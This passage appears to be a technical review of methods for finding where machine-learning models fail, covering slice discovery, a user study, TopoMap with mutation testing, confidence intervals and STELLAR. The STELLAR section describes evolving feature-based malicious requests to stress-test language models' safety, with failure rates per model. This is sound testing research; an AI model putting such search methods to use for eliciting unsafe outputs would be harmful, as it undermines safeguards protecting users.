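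The results also depend on how researchers prepare the data. In Waterbirds, a standard test, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, and the slices are the exceptions. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists a precision-at-10 of 1.00 for Domino on this dataset, but *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) measured 0.53 with an ordinary classifier. A likely reason is that Konforti and colleagues replaced the official validation set, where bird and background are uncorrelated, with training images, where they are correlated, which made the exceptions much rarer. They also chose the number of groups with the silhouette index, which may not suit Domino.

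Konforti and colleagues also report the share of the whole group that belongs to the true slice. For Domino on Waterbirds, this share was only 0.05. Half of the ten most typical images belonged to the slice, but nearly all the others did not, so an engineer who inspected only the top ten would overestimate the share.

Their own method, CB-SLICE, reached a precision-at-10 of 0.78 to 0.83 on Waterbirds. It requires a model that first predicts named concepts, such as a bird's size, and then derives the class from them. It clusters only the images that the model gets wrong, so, like HUDD, it does not give a failure rate. This also gives it an advantage in this comparison, because the true slices are overrepresented among errors. Its results showed that the background is only part of the problem. The model was right on about 80% of landbirds in front of water, and one group of failures consisted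 of landbirds that it had mistaken for medium-sized birds. In this dataset, 94% of medium-sized birds are waterbirds.

Most of these benchmarks use slices that researchers created on purpose. Zhang and colleagues at Apple built a benchmark from real failures of four object detectors and a segmentation model. Three experts defined 42 slices, such as bicycles partly hidden by a person, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching failures to them. But the researchers then replaced all predictions outside these slices with correct answers, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a method can find the slices among the many other mistakes that a real detector makes.

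Their method, GH-ESD, uses a language model rather than clustering to propose conditions that might cause failures. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each condition, and GH-ESD keeps the conditions for which the error rate rises with the score. On the detection slices, its precision-at-10 was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for *HiBug2* and 0.28 for FACTS, which clusters embeddings. Domino and PlaneSpot were not in this comparison. GH-ESD still reached 0.62 with only the conditions that the language model proposed from general knowledge, but it reached just 0.21 with only those the model derived from the images. It is thus good at confirming known weaknesses of detectors, but much worse at finding those specific to one dataset.

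## A test of whether people draw correct conclusions from clusters

The benchmarks for Domino and PlaneSpot measure how well a group of images matches a slice that researchers already know. In practice, an engineer looks at the group, writes down what its images seem to share, and may then spend months collecting more data of that kind. If the description is wrong, much of that work is wasted. In SAFE's user study, students only had to pick from a list the property that the researchers expected. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) asked people to describe groups in their own words, then measured whether the model did worse on images that fit each description.

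### How the study worked

The researchers trained a small image network, ResNet-18, to recognise objects in COCO photographs and left its natural errors as they were. They chose five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each kind, they took the four top-ranked groups from each of Domino and PlaneSpot, plus four random sets of errors as a baseline, which made 60 groups. Every image contained the object, so an error always meant the model had missed it.

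The 15 participants were computer science students with some experience of machine learning. Each saw 12 groups without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, the screen showed 20 images, with red borders around the errors. The participant wrote one description of the group, such as "broccoli on pizza", and marked the images that fit it. Three people described each group, for a total of 180 descriptions.

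Johnson and colleagues checked each description as follows:

1. They used CLIP to rank the test images of the object by their similarity to the description.
2. They looked through the 80 highest-ranked images and kept up to 40 that fit, without knowing how the model had done on them.
3. They compared the model's accuracy on these images with its accuracy on the 100 images closest to a plain prompt such as "a photo of broccoli".
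4. They counted the description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on the images that fit.

They required at least 15 matching images, which they found for 136 of the 180 descriptions.

### How often the descriptions were correct

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Share correct | Images that fit, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 32 of 44 | 73% | 12.9 |
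| PlaneSpot | 20 of 41 | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 18 of 51 | 35% | 8.8 |

(The counts are inferred from the published percentages and standard errors, and they add up to the published total of 70 out of 136.)

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant (p = 0.0007). For PlaneSpot and random errors, the p-value was 0.38. The test treats all descriptions as independent although three people described each group, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than these p-values indicate. Random errors also led to a correct description more than a third of the time, so engineers can learn something just by browsing a model's mistakes.

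The percentages depend heavily on the comparison images. The model recognised 88% of the 100 images closest to "a photo of broccoli" but 58% of all broccoli images, probably because CLIP ranks clear, unobstructed views higher. If the model recognised 50% of the images that fit a description, the description would count as correct when compared with the 100 images (38 points lower) but incorrect when compared with all broccoli images (8 points lower).

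When Johnson and colleagues used all images of the object for comparison, the overall share of correct descriptions fell from 51% to 37%. When they also changed how CLIP searched for matching images, the share rose to 68%. Domino came first and random errors last each time, so the ranking is more reliable than the 73% figure.

The study covers one model and everyday photographs of five objects. Doctors looking at X-rays, or engineers who know their own camera, might notice things that students miss. Participants saw only 20 images per group and could not search for others, though several said that being able to search would have helped.

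### Why a coherent group can mislead

Researchers often judge a group by its coherence, for example by how many of its images fit one description. In this study, coherence did not predict whether the description was correct. The rank correlation between the number of images that fit and the model's drop in accuracy was 0.08, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Among descriptions that fit at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions from Domino and PlaneSpot. The sample of about 85 descriptions could be too small to show a weak relation, but it was probably large enough to show a strong one.

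Plumb and colleagues' example of zebras with people helps explain this. Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs of zebras, and the model recognises 900 of them, or 90%. People appear in 200 of the photographs, and the model recognises 180 of those, also 90%. A method that looks for errors returns the other 20 as a group. The model fails on every image in this group, and they all show zebras with people, but the presence of people makes no difference to its accuracy.

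Now suppose another group of 20 failures contains 14 zebras in tall grass and 6 other zebras. The test set has 40 photographs of zebras in tall grass, and the model recognises only 16 of them. This group is less coherent, but its most obvious description is correct:

| | Zebras with people | Zebras in tall grass |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the group that fit | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Accuracy on those images | 0% | 0% |
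| All test images that fit | 200 | 40 |
| Accuracy on all of them | 90% | 40% |

Coherence is the share of the group that fits the description. Whether the description is correct depends on how often the model fails on all images that fit it, including those outside the group. Because Domino and PlaneSpot use the model's output to form groups, the 180 recognised zebras with people may end up in a different group. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this is why coherent groups misled participants, but they did not test it directly.

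People also disagreed about what the images in a group had in common. All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three gave different descriptions for 30%. This count was lenient, because two descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators thought they were. One likely reason is that a group can mix several kinds of image. In a pilot study that allowed more than one concept, participants often combined two, such as giraffes in silhouette or giraffes with a striped animal. A team can treat different descriptions as separate hypotheses and check each one.

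### Measuring accuracy on all matching examples

To check a description, an engineer should collect every example that fits it, whether the model was right or wrong, and calculate

gap = accuracy on all images of the object − accuracy on all images that fit the description.

The gap is 0 percentage points for zebras with people (90% − 90%) and 50 percentage points for zebras in tall grass (90% − 40%).

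Yuan, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *VibE*, interviewed seven machine learning engineers at a technology company and found that they seldom tested their explanations for failures before changing the model or the data. One engineer had looked at photographs of burgers that a food detector located poorly. All of them had other dishes in the background, but it was unclear whether fries, bread, both or neither caused the problem. Measuring the detector's performance separately on burgers with fries, with bread and with neither would help to answer this.

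*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) divides the number of a language model's wrong answers by the number of its right answers on questions of a given kind. A ratio of 0.5 means the model fails on one question in three. In the paper's user study, teaching people a model's failure patterns helped them anticipate its mistakes, but this benefit did not show up in the accuracy of people working with the model.

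### SemSlicer: finding the matches with a language model

Finding all the matching examples can be a lot of work. SemSlicer, which Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) present in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, does this for text. In their example, an engineer suspects that a toxicity classifier wrongly flags comments related to Muslims. Searching for "Muslim" and "Islam" misses relevant comments that use neither word. SemSlicer instead asks a language model about every comment. In its most accurate automatic version, it works as follows:

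1. It turns the engineer's keyword into a yes-or-no question about whether a text is related to that topic.
2. It clusters the dataset with k-means and takes one text from each of eight clusters, to get a varied set of examples.
3. A large language model answers the question for these eight texts.
4. A smaller, cheaper model receives the question and the eight answers, and then labels the whole dataset.

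The engineer can then measure the classifier's accuracy on all the texts labelled "yes".

Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 known slices from four datasets. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of true members that SemSlicer finds with the share of its matches that are true members. The average was 71.6% for the automatic version and 75.9% when a researcher helped write the instructions. The automatic scores ranged from 30% for comments about men to 97% for book reviews. Some apparent mistakes came from the reference labels, because when the researchers reread 40 texts that SemSlicer had supposedly included by mistake, they decided that 24 did belong.

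The classifiers were significantly less accurate on 7 of the 26 true slices than on the corresponding datasets. SemSlicer's versions of the slices showed all seven of these drops, and one that wasn't real. The false drop was on texts about gay people in a hate speech test. The classifier's accuracy was 70.6% on the true slice, close to the 69.4% for the whole dataset, but 63.8% on the texts that SemSlicer selected. An imperfect slice can therefore mislead an engineer. Only one of the seven real drops reached the 20 points that Johnson and colleagues required, so many of the descriptions they counted as incorrect may have pointed to smaller weaknesses.

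Labelling 6,000 comments for one slice cost $0.26 to $1.70 when automated, and up to $9.56 with human help. Yang and colleagues estimate that crowdworkers would have cost $432. Newer language models would probably be more accurate and cheaper.

The engineer still has to say exactly what the slice should contain. In a case study with one researcher, the keyword "gender" returned many texts that contained words such as "he" or "she", but the researcher was interested in power imbalances. After the criterion changed, the researcher agreed with most of the matches.

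### VISLIX: checking a hypothesis visually

*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) lets engineers explore an object detector's mistakes on a map. It computes embeddings of each detected or missed object and its surroundings, reduces their dimensionality with UMAP and clusters the mistakes with HDBSCAN. It then adds nearby correct detections to each cluster to estimate how well the detector performs there. Language models write an explanation for each cluster. Engineers can also create their own groups by typing a description or selecting an area of the map.

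One expert wondered whether snow made a car detector fail and searched for cars in snow. The resulting group had 5 false alarms and 8 missed cars. The detector's precision on this group, the share of reported cars that were real, was 0.38, and its recall, the share of real cars it found, was 0.27. For all cars, precision was about 0.80 and recall was about 0.78.

This group is only weak evidence that snow is a serious problem, because it contains just three correct detections and the text search looks only through explanations of mistakes. VISLIX adds correct detections whose embeddings are close to those mistakes, whether or not they show snow, so it may leave out many snowy images in which the detector found the car. This is the same problem as with the zebras. A proper check would search all the images for snow.

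Six experts on driver assistance systems tried VISLIX and generally liked it, but the study did not measure whether their conclusions were correct. Two experts found some explanations superficial. For one group of dog images, the explanation given was that the detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog. Yan and colleagues think it more likely that these objects hid part of the dog or that the detector had located only part of it.

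The groups were still useful for retraining. Experts had saved eight groups for a person detector, and the researchers trained the detector for one more round on training images similar to those groups. Its mean average precision, a standard score for detectors, rose from 75.4% to between 78% and 79%. Another round on the original training data lowered the score to 72.7%. The selected images may have improved the detector even if the explanations of its mistakes were wrong.

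### How many examples a check needs

A group as small as the one for snow gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. Even with the 15 images that Johnson and colleagues required, the standard error is about 13 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%, so some of their descriptions probably fell on the wrong side of the 20-point threshold.

Chance is a bigger problem when someone tests many descriptions, as GH-ESD does. In one version of this method, Zhang and colleagues rate each description by the steepest rise in errors within any window of objects with similar scores. A window may contain as few as five objects, and with many windows, a steep rise can easily occur by chance.

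*Measurement Under Selection* proposes choosing promising patterns on one part of the data and checking them on another. The procedure reports a pattern only if the difference in error rates has the same direction in the second part and is at least 10 percentage points. This makes false findings less common but requires a lot of data. In simulations with 75 or 80 examples in each part, the procedure confirmed a real 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be about 36 points for the procedure to confirm it 80% of the time.

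An engineer who tests just one description with a simple comparison needs less data, but still more than a typical cluster provides. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 90% to 80% at the usual 5% significance level, the engineer needs about 200 examples that fit the description and 200 that do not.

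## TopoMap: dividing all test inputs into regions

Checking a description of a failure covers only one kind of input at a time. An engineer can instead divide the whole test set into regions before looking at any failures, then count the failures in each. *TOPOMAP* (De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella, 2026) automates this division. Each region has a failure rate, as with Domino and PlaneSpot, but TopoMap's borders don't depend on the model's mistakes, so engineers can use one map for several models.

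### Building the map

TopoMap tries many combinations of embedding and clustering algorithm and keeps one:

1. It reduces every training and test input to a shorter list of numbers in several ways, including PCA and UMAP.
2. It clusters each version of the data with k-means, HDBSCAN, BIRCH (which builds a tree of similar inputs) and affinity propagation (which picks typical inputs and assigns the others to them).
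3. For each resulting map, it trains a neural network on the original inputs to predict which cluster an input belongs to.
4. It measures how well this network tells each pair of clusters apart on the test inputs.
5. It keeps the map whose hardest pair is the easiest to tell apart.

K-means and BIRCH require the number of clusters as an input. TopoMap starts with the number of classes, labels each cluster with its most common class, and measures how often this label is correct for test inputs. It then adds clusters until this accuracy levels off, which for ten classes means that ten more clusters add less than about one percentage point. The number of clusters therefore depends on the correct labels but not on the predictions of the model under test.

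The formula for telling clusters A and B apart gives extra weight to the smaller cluster. It simplifies to

½ × (share of A recognised + share of B recognised),

leaving out inputs that the network assigns to a third cluster. Suppose the network recognises 90 of 100 images in A and 12 of 20 in B. The result is (0.90 + 0.60)/2 = 0.75, although 85% of the 120 images are correct. A network that guesses scores about 0.5.

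De Vita and colleagues tested TopoMap on six datasets:

| Dataset | Test inputs | Embedding | Clustering | Regions | Hardest pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 10,000 | SVD | k-means | 90 | 0.94 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10,000 | PCA | k-means | 40 | 0.92 |
| Speech of five politicians | 1,350 | t-SNE | k-means | 40 | 0.44 |
| News articles (Reuters) | 2,246 | PCA | BIRCH | 138 | 0.68 |
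| Road images for steering | 2,432 | t-SNE | BIRCH | 9 | 0.99 |
| Synthetic eyes for gaze direction | 25,857 | LDA | k-means | 27 | 0.92 |

SVD is closely related to PCA, t-SNE is a non-linear method similar to UMAP, and LDA looks for directions that separate known classes. UMAP was never selected, although the Luxembourg group recommends it for clustering failures. One likely reason is that TopoMap starts from raw inputs such as pixels, and Lowe and colleagues found that raw pixels are one of the few kinds of input on which PCA usually does best.

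The average over all pairs of regions was at least 0.98 on every dataset. But in the best speech map, the network could not tell the hardest pair apart at all, even though the map's silhouette index of 0.38 was almost the highest of the six. The rule for choosing a map also favours coarse ones. Nine regions form 36 pairs and 138 form 9,453, so a fine map is more likely to contain a difficult pair.

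### Regions that a network can learn

A neural network can learn borders that mean nothing to people. Suppose the average brightness of a set of photographs is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and k-means splits them at 50. The photographs don't form two natural groups, but a network could easily learn the rule and would score close to 1. K-means also draws straight borders in the space that PCA, SVD or LDA produces, which makes them fairly easy to learn. This may partly explain why such combinations won on three of the six datasets.

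De Vita and colleagues asked 80 people to sort images between pairs of regions after seeing a few examples from each region. Forty people sorted digits and 40 sorted CIFAR-10 photographs. They were right 67% of the time on digits and 62% on photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. A network trained on the same pairs sorted 91% of the same digits and 87% of the same photographs correctly.

On digits, people tended to struggle with the same pairs as TopoMap's network (a correlation of 0.74). On photographs, the correlation was only 0.35 and not quite statistically significant. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because the network had learned from all the training images in each region. The pairs in the study were also harder overall than a random sample would be. Still, a high score from the network does not guarantee that an engineer will see what separates two regions.

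The regions mostly reflect simple visual properties. For example, of three regions that contain the digit five, one shows thin slanted strokes, another thick wide digits, and the third thick compact digits. Three regions with horses differ in their backgrounds, which are dark, white, or bright and outdoors. An engineer can name these differences, but they may have little to do with why a model fails.

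### Mutation analysis

De Vita and colleagues used mutation analysis, a technique from conventional software testing, to find out whether the regions help to expose faults. In conventional testing, a tool makes small changes to a program, such as replacing a plus with a minus. Each changed program is a mutant, and a test kills a mutant if the mutant produces a different result from the original program. A test suite that kills few mutants would probably miss many real faults too.

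DeepCrime applies mutation testing to neural networks. It changes the training data or the training program, for example by deleting images, assigning wrong labels or lowering the learning rate, and then trains the network again to produce a mutant. Two networks can differ by chance, so DeepCrime trains several copies of both the original and the mutant. A set of inputs kills the mutant if the two groups' performance on it differs significantly. A single input is a "contributor" if the mutated copies get it wrong more often than the original copies do.

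The verdict can depend on which copies the tool happens to compare. The 2022 paper *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks* repeated DeepCrime's test with different copies. Deleting 31% of the training data gave a stable result, but for other amounts the probability of a kill ranged from 13% to 85%.

For each mutant, De Vita and colleagues sorted TopoMap's regions by their share of contributors. They started with the region that had the highest share and added others until the combined inputs killed the mutant. They then drew the same number of inputs at random and checked whether those killed it too:

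| Dataset | Share of test inputs used | Mutants killed by random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2.5% | 42% |
| Photographs | 5.0% | 74% |
| Speech | 3.6% | 49% |
| News articles | 10.1% | 41% |
| Steering | 30.3% | 88% |
| Gaze direction | 4.0% | 99% |
| Average | 9% | 65% |

TopoMap's regions killed 100% of these mutants, using 9% of the inputs on average. But the 100% follows from the procedure, which only stops once the mutant is dead. (These are mutants that the whole test set can kill, so it always succeeds eventually.)

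The comparison with 65% is also uneven, because the procedure selects regions using information about which inputs are contributors, and random selection does not. This information would help with any division of the test set, even a random one. When DeepCrime changed the digit classifier's activation function, about 1.9% of the test digits were contributors. If the 10,000 digits were divided into 90 groups at random, each group would have about two contributors on average, but the best group would typically have six, or about 5% of its digits. The figure for TopoMap's selected regions was 9.6%, so the map does seem to concentrate contributors, but much of its advantage over random inputs could come from picking the best groups afterwards.

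The same problem affects the mutants that the whole test set could not kill. On digits, selected regions killed 93% of them, compared with 4% for random inputs. Some of these kills may be real, because a small weakness can disappear in the average over 10,000 digits. Others may be false, because some inputs will be contributors by chance even if a mutant is no worse than the original, and a set built from the regions with the most contributors will tend to show a difference.

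De Vita and colleagues could settle this by choosing regions with some of the trained copies and testing those regions on the others. *SubROC* (2025), a method for finding subgroups on which a classifier performs unusually, similarly searches one part of the data and tests the subgroups it finds on another.

DeepGini, an older method, ranks inputs by how uncertain the original model is about them and uses no information about mutants. When it selected as many digits as TopoMap, its selection killed 70% of the mutants, and 45% of the selected digits were contributors, compared with 25% for TopoMap. Engineers who can see the model's confidence may therefore find difficult inputs more easily without a map, but a ranked list does not show what those inputs have in common.

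The same regions recur across many mutants, which is better evidence for the map. On digits, one region was part of the killing set for 68% of the mutants, and 24 of the 90 regions together killed 92%. An engineer could test these regions first when looking for a new fault. The regions may simply contain digits that are hard for any model, but such digits are still useful for testing.

### TopoMap and DeepHyperion on digits

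De Vita and colleagues also compared TopoMap with DeepHyperion's grid of human-chosen features. They placed the existing MNIST test digits in both maps, so the comparison tested DeepHyperion's grid but not its search. They divided both maps by digit and kept the number of groups similar, with an average of 39.5 per digit for TopoMap and 37.8 for DeepHyperion.

The two maps group the digits quite differently. Their similarity is 0.61, on a scale where 1 means that the groups of one map fit inside those of the other. In the sets that killed mutants, 96% of TopoMap's digits and 88% of DeepHyperion's were contributors.

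However, these sets contained only about 0.03% and 0.045% of the 10,000 test digits, or roughly three and five digits. A group with a single digit has a contributor share of either 0% or 100%, and the procedure takes the 100% groups first. The difference of eight percentage points may therefore depend more on how many tiny groups each map has than on how well it describes weaknesses.

De Vita and colleagues also compared how well the maps separated misclassified digits from the rest for six networks. TopoMap did better for three and DeepHyperion for the other three. TopoMap's main advantage is therefore that nobody has to define and measure features, but this leaves its regions without names.

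### Artificial and real faults

All these results concern artificial faults, which may affect different inputs from real ones. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) used two measures to compare DeepCrime's mutants with 86 real faults in training programs and data. Coupling is the share of a mutant's failures that the real fault also causes. Overlap is the number of failures that both cause, divided by the number that at least one causes.

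Suppose a real fault makes a model fail on 100 test inputs, a mutant makes it fail on 40, and 24 inputs cause both to fail. Coupling is 24/40 = 60%, but overlap is 24/(100 + 40 − 24), or about 21%. The actual results were similar. Median coupling was above 50% for most kinds of mutant, while median overlap was between about 15% and 25%. Mutants made by altering a network after training were less realistic on both measures.

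*TensorMutation* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2026), a later comparison, is less favourable to DeepCrime. On 12 real faults, it measured a median overlap of 0.130 for DeepCrime's mutants, hardly more than the 0.117 for random changes to the network's weights. DeepCrime's mutants were also typically much milder than the real faults. Twelve faults are too few for a firm conclusion, and all the networks were of a simple type. But a region that kills many mutants could easily miss most of the failures that a real fault causes.

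### Failure rates in a large and a small region

Engineers can find where their own model fails without mutants by running it on the labelled test set and calculating the failure rate in each region. Some regions are small, however, which makes their failure rates less reliable.

Suppose a model fails on 600 of 10,000 test images, or 6%. In a region with 500 images it fails on 50, or 10%, and in a region with 20 images it fails on 3, or 15%. The small region looks worse. To see how uncertain these rates are, an engineer can compute the Wilson interval, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends over the usual approximation for small samples. For a measured rate p among n inputs, its two ends are

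(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| | Large region | Small region |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 500 | 20 |
| Failures | 50 | 3 |
| Failure rate | 10% | 15% |
| 95% interval | 7.7% to 12.9% | 5.2% to 36.0% |

The interval for the large region lies entirely above 6%, so the model probably has a weakness there. The interval for the small region includes 6%, so that region could be ordinary. The usual approximation, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), gives −0.6% to 30.6% for the small region, although a failure rate cannot be negative. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that Wilson intervals usually contain the true rate about as often as they should. In the worst case, with 11 inputs, a 95% interval contained it 89% of the time.

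As with Domino's groups, an engineer who picks the worst of 90 regions has to allow for chance. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) does this by comparing each subgroup with all the remaining examples and applying a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 90 regions, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.0006. The large region passes, with a p-value of about 0.0001. The small one has a p-value of about 0.09, which would not be significant even without the correction. It would need at least 5 failures among its 20 images to pass this test. However, the test is unreliable for so few images, and an exact calculation would require 7 failures.

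Small groups are a common problem in practice. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compared two kinds of clinical model across 156 patient groups, but only 57 were large enough for a reliable comparison. The largest apparent difference was in a group whose estimate was very uncertain.

The small region may still contain the more serious weakness. The engineer can collect more images from it and calculate the failure rate using only the new images. If the model fails on 12 of 80 new images, the rate is again 15%, but the interval is now 8.8% to 24.4%.

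### Weaknesses that the map hides

Because TopoMap ignores the model's errors when it draws borders, it can split a weakness across several regions. Suppose a model fails on 24 of 30 images (80%) in which a driver wears reflective glasses, and these images are divided equally among three regions of 400 images each. If the model fails on 6% of the other images, each region has a failure rate of about 7.9%, with an interval of 5.6% to 10.9%, so none of the three stands out. Domino or PlaneSpot might group these failures together, but testers would then need new data to measure the group's true failure rate.

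More regions don't necessarily help. If they still divide the images by background, each region may contain only one or two drivers with reflective glasses, which makes its failure rate less certain. De Vita and colleagues suggest using embeddings designed for the type of data, which might separate such images better than raw pixels.

TopoMap can only divide the inputs it receives. An empty cell in DeepHyperion's grid shows that a combination of features is missing, but a map made of clusters has no empty regions. If a test set has no photographs taken at night, the map looks complete even though it covers only daytime. Clustering the training and test inputs together shows which regions have few training examples, and De Vita and colleagues plan to generate new inputs for regions where failures are common. But neither step would add night photographs if both sets lack them.

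## STELLAR: evolutionary search for failures of language model applications

A search can create inputs that a test set lacks, but text is hard to change gradually. Swapping letters in a restaurant request mostly produces nonsense, and there is no obvious sentence halfway between two others. In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by evolving a description of the request, which a language model then turns into text. They developed the method with BMW, whose in-car assistant is one of the applications they tested.

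### Describing a request by its features

For an assistant that recommends places to drivers, the description has three groups of features:

- content, such as the type of venue, cuisine, price, rating, parking and payment method
- style, such as politeness, slang, and whether the driver names the venue or only hints at it
- perturbations, such as missing words, fillers like "uh", and soundalikes such as "eye" for "I", which imitate errors in speech recognition

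As with DeepHyperion's grids, people choose the features in advance. Each feature has a short list of values, and together these form 11,664,000 combinations. A run of about 1,000 tests covers fewer than one in 10,000 of them.

The search algorithm works with numbers, so STELLAR encodes each value by its position in the list. Crossover can blend ordered values, such as ratings, but it only swaps unordered ones, such as cuisines. Otherwise, blending German and Italian food could produce Indian food because it comes between them in the list. Fixed rules remove combinations that make no sense, such as a hospital with a cuisine.

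### One test from features to verdict

Suppose the search proposes a polite request with a filler word for an Italian restaurant with a rating of 4. The test then runs as follows:

1. STELLAR encodes the features. The possible ratings are 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5. Counting from zero, 4 is at position 1, so its code is 1/4 = 0.25.
2. GPT-4o-mini receives the features and ten example requests, and writes: "Could you, um, find an Italian restaurant rated at least 4, please?"
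3. The assistant offers directions to a place called Golden Dragon. It also returns a data record, which lists a Chinese restaurant with a rating of 3.5.
4. A second call to GPT-4o-mini judges the assistant's wording.
5. A program compares the data record with the requested features.
6. The test counts as a failure if either score is below 0.75.

The judge rates the relevance R, directness D and follow-up P of the answer. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, these ratings give

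f₁ = 0.55 R + 0.30 D + 0.15 P.

The answer sounds helpful, so f₁ could well be 1. For the data record, the type of venue has a weight of 2 and every other requested feature a weight of 1. The venue type matches, the cuisine does not, and the rating is one step away, a distance of 0.25. Dividing by the total weight gives

f₂ = (2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 0.75) / 4 = 0.69,

so the test is a failure.

Because of the threshold, the failure counts leave out some wrong restaurants and include some harmless answers. If the Chinese restaurant had a rating of 4, f₂ would be exactly 0.75 and the test would pass, although the driver asked for Italian food. Each further requirement that the restaurant meets reduces the weight of the wrong cuisine. A fully relevant answer that is slightly wordy and lacks a follow-up question, however, has an f₁ of 0.70 and fails.

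STELLAR keeps a population of 20 tests and evolves them with NSGA-II, the algorithm used in the braking study, to minimize both scores. It also removes near-duplicate requests, which are those whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with another request's.

### More failures than random search

Sorokin and colleagues tested six language models with malicious requests, scoring the answers only by the judge's rating of their safety. They also tested two navigation assistants, an open-source one and BMW's. They compared STELLAR with random search and with a combinatorial method that covers the combinations of any four features. For the malicious requests, they also compared it with ASTRAL, an earlier tool that works through a table of feature combinations. Each method had two hours per run for the malicious requests and three for navigation, and they averaged the results over six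 runs.

On safety, the share of STELLAR's tests that failed ranged from 27% for GPT-5-Chat to 80% for the much smaller Mistral 7B, on average 2.2 times the share for the best baseline. On navigation, it ranged from 24% to 39%, on average 2.5 times the share for the baselines.

An engineer at BMW with seven years of experience reviewed nine types of failure in the company's assistant and considered all of them realistic. Two were new to him. In one, the assistant misunderstood a name in a garbled request, and in the other, it gave the driver technical instructions about database filters. STELLAR accounted for 83% of the failures of the first type and 60% of the second. The 60% is close to what would be expected, because a method that finds 2.5 times as many failures as each of two baselines accounts for 56% of all failures.

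STELLAR was less successful at finding different kinds of failure. On four of the six models in the safety test, random search reached more clusters of failures. For Mistral 7B, for example, random search reached 92% of the clusters and STELLAR reached 82%. STELLAR had concentrated on combinations that were already producing failures.

### Rewarding distance from earlier failures

Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, tried to correct this with two ideas from DeepJanus. The first is an archive of failing requests. A new failure enters the archive A only if its embedding is more than 0.2 away from every request already there. The search then has an additional objective, to maximise

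min d(t, x), with t ranging over the requests in A,

which is the distance from a request x to the most similar one in the archive.

The second idea is to replace the tests furthest from failure with new ones. One version, STELLAR-D, draws the replacements at random. The other, STELLAR-DS, draws several candidates for each replacement and picks the one furthest from the archive.

The researchers repeated the earlier experiments with newer models and added two assistants that control windows, lights and heating. In total, they ran more than a million tests on 18 combinations of application and model, with two hours per run. The table shows the number of failures per run, averaged over the models, and the coverage, which is the share of failure clusters that a method reached:

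| Application | Failures: STELLAR | STELLAR-DS | Random | Coverage: STELLAR | STELLAR-DS | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 207 | 120 | 77 | 50% | 58% | 65% |
| Navigation, open-source | 136 | 91 | 50 | 75% | 86% | 82% |
| Navigation, BMW | 196 | 147 | 125 | 94% | 99% | 94% |
| Car control, open-source | 90 | 50 | 25 | 47% | 50% | 54% |

STELLAR-DS found fewer failures than STELLAR in all four cases but covered more clusters. On BMW's car control, it found about as many failures as random search (147 and 144), and all methods had 95% or 96% coverage. STELLAR-D produced similar results, with slightly higher coverage on safety (60%).

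STELLAR-DS and random search both had an average coverage of 78% across the five applications. Rewarding diversity therefore mostly recovered the variety that the original search had lost, and STELLAR-DS still found more failures than random search on four applications.

### How the kinds of failure were counted

To define kinds of failure, the researchers pooled the failures from all methods and computed an embedding of each request together with its answer. They reduced the number of dimensions in the embeddings with PCA. As in HUDD, they then grouped the embeddings with hierarchical clustering, which merges similar groups step by step. They used the silhouette index to choose the number of clusters. They had also tried DBSCAN, but it labelled a large share of the failures as noise.

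The researchers drew equally large random samples from each method's failures, as many as the least successful method had found, and averaged the coverage over 20 draws. Unlike the cluster counts for DreamTest, this comparison therefore does not favour methods that find more failures. It measures how varied a method's failures are, not how many kinds it found in two hours.

Suppose one method finds 100 failures, split 90, 6, 3 and 1 across four clusters, and another finds 20 failures, five in each cluster. Both methods reach all four clusters, but a sample of 20 failures from the first covers only 2.4 clusters on average (61%), compared with 100% for the second. The first method is therefore no worse for an engineer who intends to read every failure, but the second is better for one who has time to read only 20.

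The researchers also report entropy, which measures how evenly the failures are spread. If pₖ is the share of failures in cluster k and K is the number of clusters, the normalised entropy is

−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ / log K.

It is 0.30 for the first method and 1 for the second. In the experiments, the overall averages were 0.85 for STELLAR and 0.89 for both STELLAR-DS and random search.

These clusters may reflect the topics of the requests more than the causes of the failures. Two requests about seat heating have similar embeddings even if the assistant ignored one and misheard the other. The measure also somewhat favours the diversified search, because that search rewards distance between request embeddings and the clusters depend partly on the same requests.

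Coverage is also easy to achieve when there are few clusters. Negi, Sorokin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants*, found an average of two to four clusters per model, with silhouette scores of 0.08 to 0.25. Their guided method covered 97% of the clusters, and the unguided baseline covered 99%.

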